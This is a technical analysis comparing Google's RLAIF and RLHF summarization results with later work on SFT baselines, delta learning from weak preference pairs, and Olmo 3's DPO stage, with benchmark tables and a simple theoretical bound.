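Google mainly claims that AI labels work about as well as human labels. A weak baseline doesn't undermine this comparison, because the RLAIF and RLHF policies started from the same SFT model and raters also compared them directly. Training that model on better example answers would have given both policies a better start.

A weak start could still have made the tie easier to reach, because almost any sensible labeler can help improve a model with obvious faults. Google's own data fit this reading, since labels from PaLM 2 XS improved the policy almost as much as PaLM 2 L's did, despite being much less accurate. After stronger fine-tuning, the remaining differences between answers would be subtler, and human and AI labels might no longer do equally well. Google didn't repeat the comparison from a stronger start, so it showed a tie only for policies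 that begin roughly where its own began.

The criticism applies much more strongly to the claim that RLAIF improves on SFT. Sharma and colleagues found that AI feedback clearly beat SFT only when the labeler was better than the teacher that wrote the SFT answers. Google's summarization experiment met that condition by a wide margin, so the Stanford hypothesis predicts Google's gain but explains it differently. Part of the 71% win rate may reflect the limits of Reddit summaries as training data, rather than what reinforcement learning can add to a well-trained model.

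### What baseline was missing?

Google could have tested this explanation with two more policies. The first would be PaLM 2 XS trained to copy PaLM 2 L's summaries of the roughly 117,000 training posts. The second would be a copy of the first, trained further on PaLM 2 L's labels. Raters would compare both with the original RLAIF policy.

If the copying policy performed as well as RLAIF, the reinforcement learning would look like a compute-intensive substitute for better examples. A clear improvement from training the copying policy further on the labels would mean that they add something copying can't.

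Google could have afforded this control. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, each summary would have cost about 1.6 cents, assuming 450 tokens of input and 40 of output. Summarizing all the training posts would have cost about $1,900, roughly a third of the $5,500 that Google's estimate implies for labeling the pairs. OpenAI did not run a similar control with human-written summaries because of the expense, but that expense no longer applies when a language model writes them.

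The extra baseline could also have controlled for length. PaLM 2 L could have written the baseline's examples to a target of about 160 characters, close to RLAIF's average, so that raters would compare summaries of nearly equal length.

Lee and colleagues also gave the summarization model only one pass through the data in supervised fine-tuning, then ran reinforcement learning for eight. They report no search for better fine-tuning settings, whereas Sharma's team fine-tuned models for up to nine passes and picked the best of several settings. One pass may well be enough for 117,000 short summaries, but a comparison of methods is more convincing when researchers have tried equally hard to make each one work.

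### Do the small-labeler runs answer the criticism?

If AI feedback only makes up for a weak teacher, it should not help when the labeler is no more capable than the policy. But it seems to have helped in Google's same-size run, where the policy still beat the SFT model after the correction for length.

But the labeler, unlike the policy, was instruction-tuned, so it may have been the better summarizer. Google could have tested this without any training by prompting the labeler to write summaries and asking people to rate them. If people had preferred those summaries to the SFT model's as often as they preferred same-size RLAIF's, the same-size run would be another case of a weak teacher.

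This objection doesn't apply to the direct scoring run on helpful dialogue. The labeler and the starting policy were the same saved model, so copying the labeler's answers would have taught the policy nothing. An experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* supports this. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own most probable answers to prompts from a pool of 50,000, and its average over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 62.7. So an inferior teacher can't explain why raters preferred Google's trained policy 66% of the time, though longer replies could explain some of that preference.

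This result matters most to developers who are training their best model, because they have no stronger model to copy. It is less relevant to those training a small model with access to a large one, as Google was in its main experiments. The latter group needs to know whether the large model's judgments or its answers are more useful, and the same-checkpoint run provides no evidence on that.

### Does the bandit argument carry over?

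In the Stanford bandit problem, copying the teacher's answers works better than learning from feedback because labels on a weak student's own answers contain almost no information about good ones. Google's reward models had less of this problem because they were trained on summaries written by OpenAI's models, often a different model for each summary in a pair. They could therefore learn what a good summary looks like even if PaLM 2 XS rarely wrote one.

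The policy still had to write a good summary before the reward model could reward it. This was probably not a serious obstacle for a quality that the SFT model shows occasionally. If the policy wrote 940,000 summaries during training, a quality present in 1% of them would appear about 9,400 times, spread over thousands of posts. Google's divergence penalty was also weak enough to let rare answers become common, since half a point of extra reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 13,000 at the optimum. The obstacle is serious for a quality that the SFT model never shows, because the reward model never scores a summary that has it.

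*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes the same limit. Preference training mostly makes a model do more of what it can already do, while SFT can add behavior the model lacked if the examples cover it. The survey makes this point about training on a fixed set of preference pairs, as in DPO, so it fits the Stanford experiments better than Google's, where the policy kept writing new summaries and getting new scores.

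When the student copies the teacher through SFT, it learns to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If the teacher never misreads a post, the student gets no practice in recovering from a misreading. Google's reinforcement learning trained the policy on its own summaries, mistakes included. Copying and feedback may therefore correct different faults, which is a reason to test them in sequence as well as against each other. Sharma and colleagues tested them in sequence, using DPO for the feedback step, and found little or no extra benefit from feedback. But their pairs always contained one answer by the teacher, so the student got less practice on its own mistakes than it would with Google's method.

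### What the Stanford researchers don't claim

Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback for instruction following, and make exceptions for human feedback and for safety.

The exception for human feedback is less convincing for Google's summaries. It depends on people writing poor examples but judging well, which fairly describes Reddit users and OpenAI's annotators. But a developer can also fine-tune on a strong model's answers before collecting any human labels. If a policy trained to copy PaLM 2 L had beaten RLAIF, it would probably have beaten RLHF too, since the two tied on summaries. RLHF's lead over the SFT model would then be due to weak examples as much as RLAIF's lead was. Many of the well-documented gains from human feedback were also measured against models trained on human-written examples.

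Harmless dialogue is the task where copying the labeler's replies is least likely to have worked as well as using its feedback, because a model that copies replies also copies the harmful ones. The labeler, PaLM 2 L, had no reinforcement learning, and Lee and colleagues don't report how often its own replies to provocative prompts were harmful. If the figure were 20%, a model that copied those replies would probably also end up near 20%, while raters judged only 12% of RLAIF's replies harmful. A labeler can reject a bad reply even if it would sometimes write one itself. Later work on safety is consistent with this, since students trained to prefer a stronger model's answers were less safe than students trained on rankings of their own answers. Still, Google's harmless rate counts evasive replies as successes, which is a separate problem.

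### Does preference training still help after strong fine-tuning?

Stated generally, the Stanford claim is that feedback adds little once a model has learned from a good enough teacher. Several open training projects have since started from models with strong supervised fine-tuning and measured how much preference training added.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives the most direct counterevidence. The researchers started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had already learned from answers by people and GPT-4o, among others. They had a small model and an even smaller one answer the same 271,000 prompts, always marked the larger model's answer as preferred, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the pairs with DPO. The hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the "delta", even if it could have written a better answer than either.

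| Preference pairs | Average score of the model behind the preferred answers | Trained model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, rated by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, most of which check for a right answer instead of using a language model as the judge. The gains therefore can't come mainly from a judge favoring models trained on its own outputs, which is a serious concern with the Stanford results.

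"Weak" is not quite the right word for Qwen 2.5 3B. It is about level with the Tülu model on average, but it scores higher on seven of the 11 benchmarks, including 63.1% against 31.2% on the mathematics test MATH. Some of the Tülu model's improvement to 42.6% on MATH may therefore come from training on the answers of a model that is better at mathematics. The Qwen 1.5B run avoids this problem on some benchmarks. That model solved 66.2% of grade-school math problems, compared with 76.0% for the Tülu model, and training on its answers raised the Tülu model to 79.8%.

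In a comparison of SFT and DPO on the same starting model, SFT helped only when the copied answers came from a stronger model, and stronger models helped more. This agrees with the Stanford study. But DPO on pairs where the 3B model's answers were preferred gained more than SFT on answers from Qwen 2.5 72B. The researchers caution that their starting model had already had strong supervised training, so it may have had little left to gain from more copying. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that preference training adds to SFT than that it can replace it.

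### Why a difference between weak answers can help

The researchers prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts points into two classes. A classifier's accuracy here depends only on the angle between its parameters and the correct ones. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher, so that 1 means perfect accuracy. Preference training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. It can improve the student if

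$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N > 0$$

$N$ measures how much the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors. When models have thousands of parameters, the errors of unrelated models point in nearly perpendicular directions, so $N$ is usually close to zero. The first term is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if the student outperforms both.

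If a student is right 80% of the time and its teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, the cosines are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the first term is 0.096. If the student is right 95% of the time, the term shrinks to 0.007. The guaranteed improvement grows roughly with the square of $\kappa$, so it falls by a factor of about 200. The theory that explains why weak pairs can help a strong student therefore also predicts smaller gains after better training, which is close to the Stanford finding. Language models are far more complicated than logistic regression, so these numbers only illustrate the tendency.

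A model that learns from the difference between two answers can also overshoot. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, which wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer, on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two. Afterwards, it wrote 81 per answer and turned almost every word into a heading. SFT on the answers with three headings lowered the number to 4.4. A slight but steady preference for longer summaries could similarly push a policy to write much longer ones, although Google's divergence penalty seems to have kept the effect moderate.

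### Results from a larger open model

*Olmo 3* provides a test on a larger scale. The Allen Institute for AI first fine-tuned its 32-billion-parameter Think model on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning written mostly by two strong models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. More supervised fine-tuning on answers by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, so the researchers paired those answers with poorer ones and trained on the pairs with DPO. This stage used about 200,000 pairs, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning.

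| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |

DPO raised scores on mathematics, programming and chat, but lowered them on following precise instructions. The 7-billion-parameter version shows the same pattern, with its score rising from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench and falling from 77.9 to 75.9 on IFEval. Repeated tests of the same model typically differed by about 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.9 on IFEval, so both changes are probably real. The chat gain disappeared in a later version of the 32B model, which had more reinforcement learning and scored 69.1 on AlpacaEval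 2, the same as after SFT.

These gains contradict the idea that preference training can't improve a model that has already learned from a strong teacher, but they are consistent with the Stanford advice to use a strong model's answers. The preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B, which scored 90.2 on LiveCodeBench, so the Olmo model was still learning from a stronger one.

### Is this still AI feedback?

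In both projects, much of the preference signal came from knowing which model had written each answer, while Google's labeler had to read both answers and pick one. When the delta learning researchers had GPT-4o relabel their best set of pairs, it agreed with the choice based on model size 80.5% of the time. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, against 63.4 for the policy trained on labels based on model size, so paying for GPT-4o's labels brought no improvement on these pairs.

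That rule doesn't work for Google's main use of AI feedback, which is to rank answers from the same model or from models of similar quality. It isn't reliable elsewhere either. Training Tülu to prefer answers by Qwen 2.5 72B over those by the 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse. DPO lowered the probability of both answers in these pairs, and the researchers suspect that this teaches a weaker model to avoid good writing. This fits the mixed results that Curci and colleagues got from single pairs of Qwen models.

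The harmful 72B pairs also complicate one of the Stanford suggestions. Sharma and colleagues expected AI feedback to do better if the pairs contained better answers. In the delta learning experiments, the gap in quality between the two answers mattered more than how good they were. The gains rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off.

Copying the strongest available model isn't a safe rule either. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which covers a related model with a different architecture, cites work by others in which the strongest teacher didn't always produce a proportionally better student, and suggests that the best teacher may depend on the base model. A developer in Google's position would have had to train PaLM 2 XS on PaLM 2 L's answers and, separately, on its labels to know which helped more.
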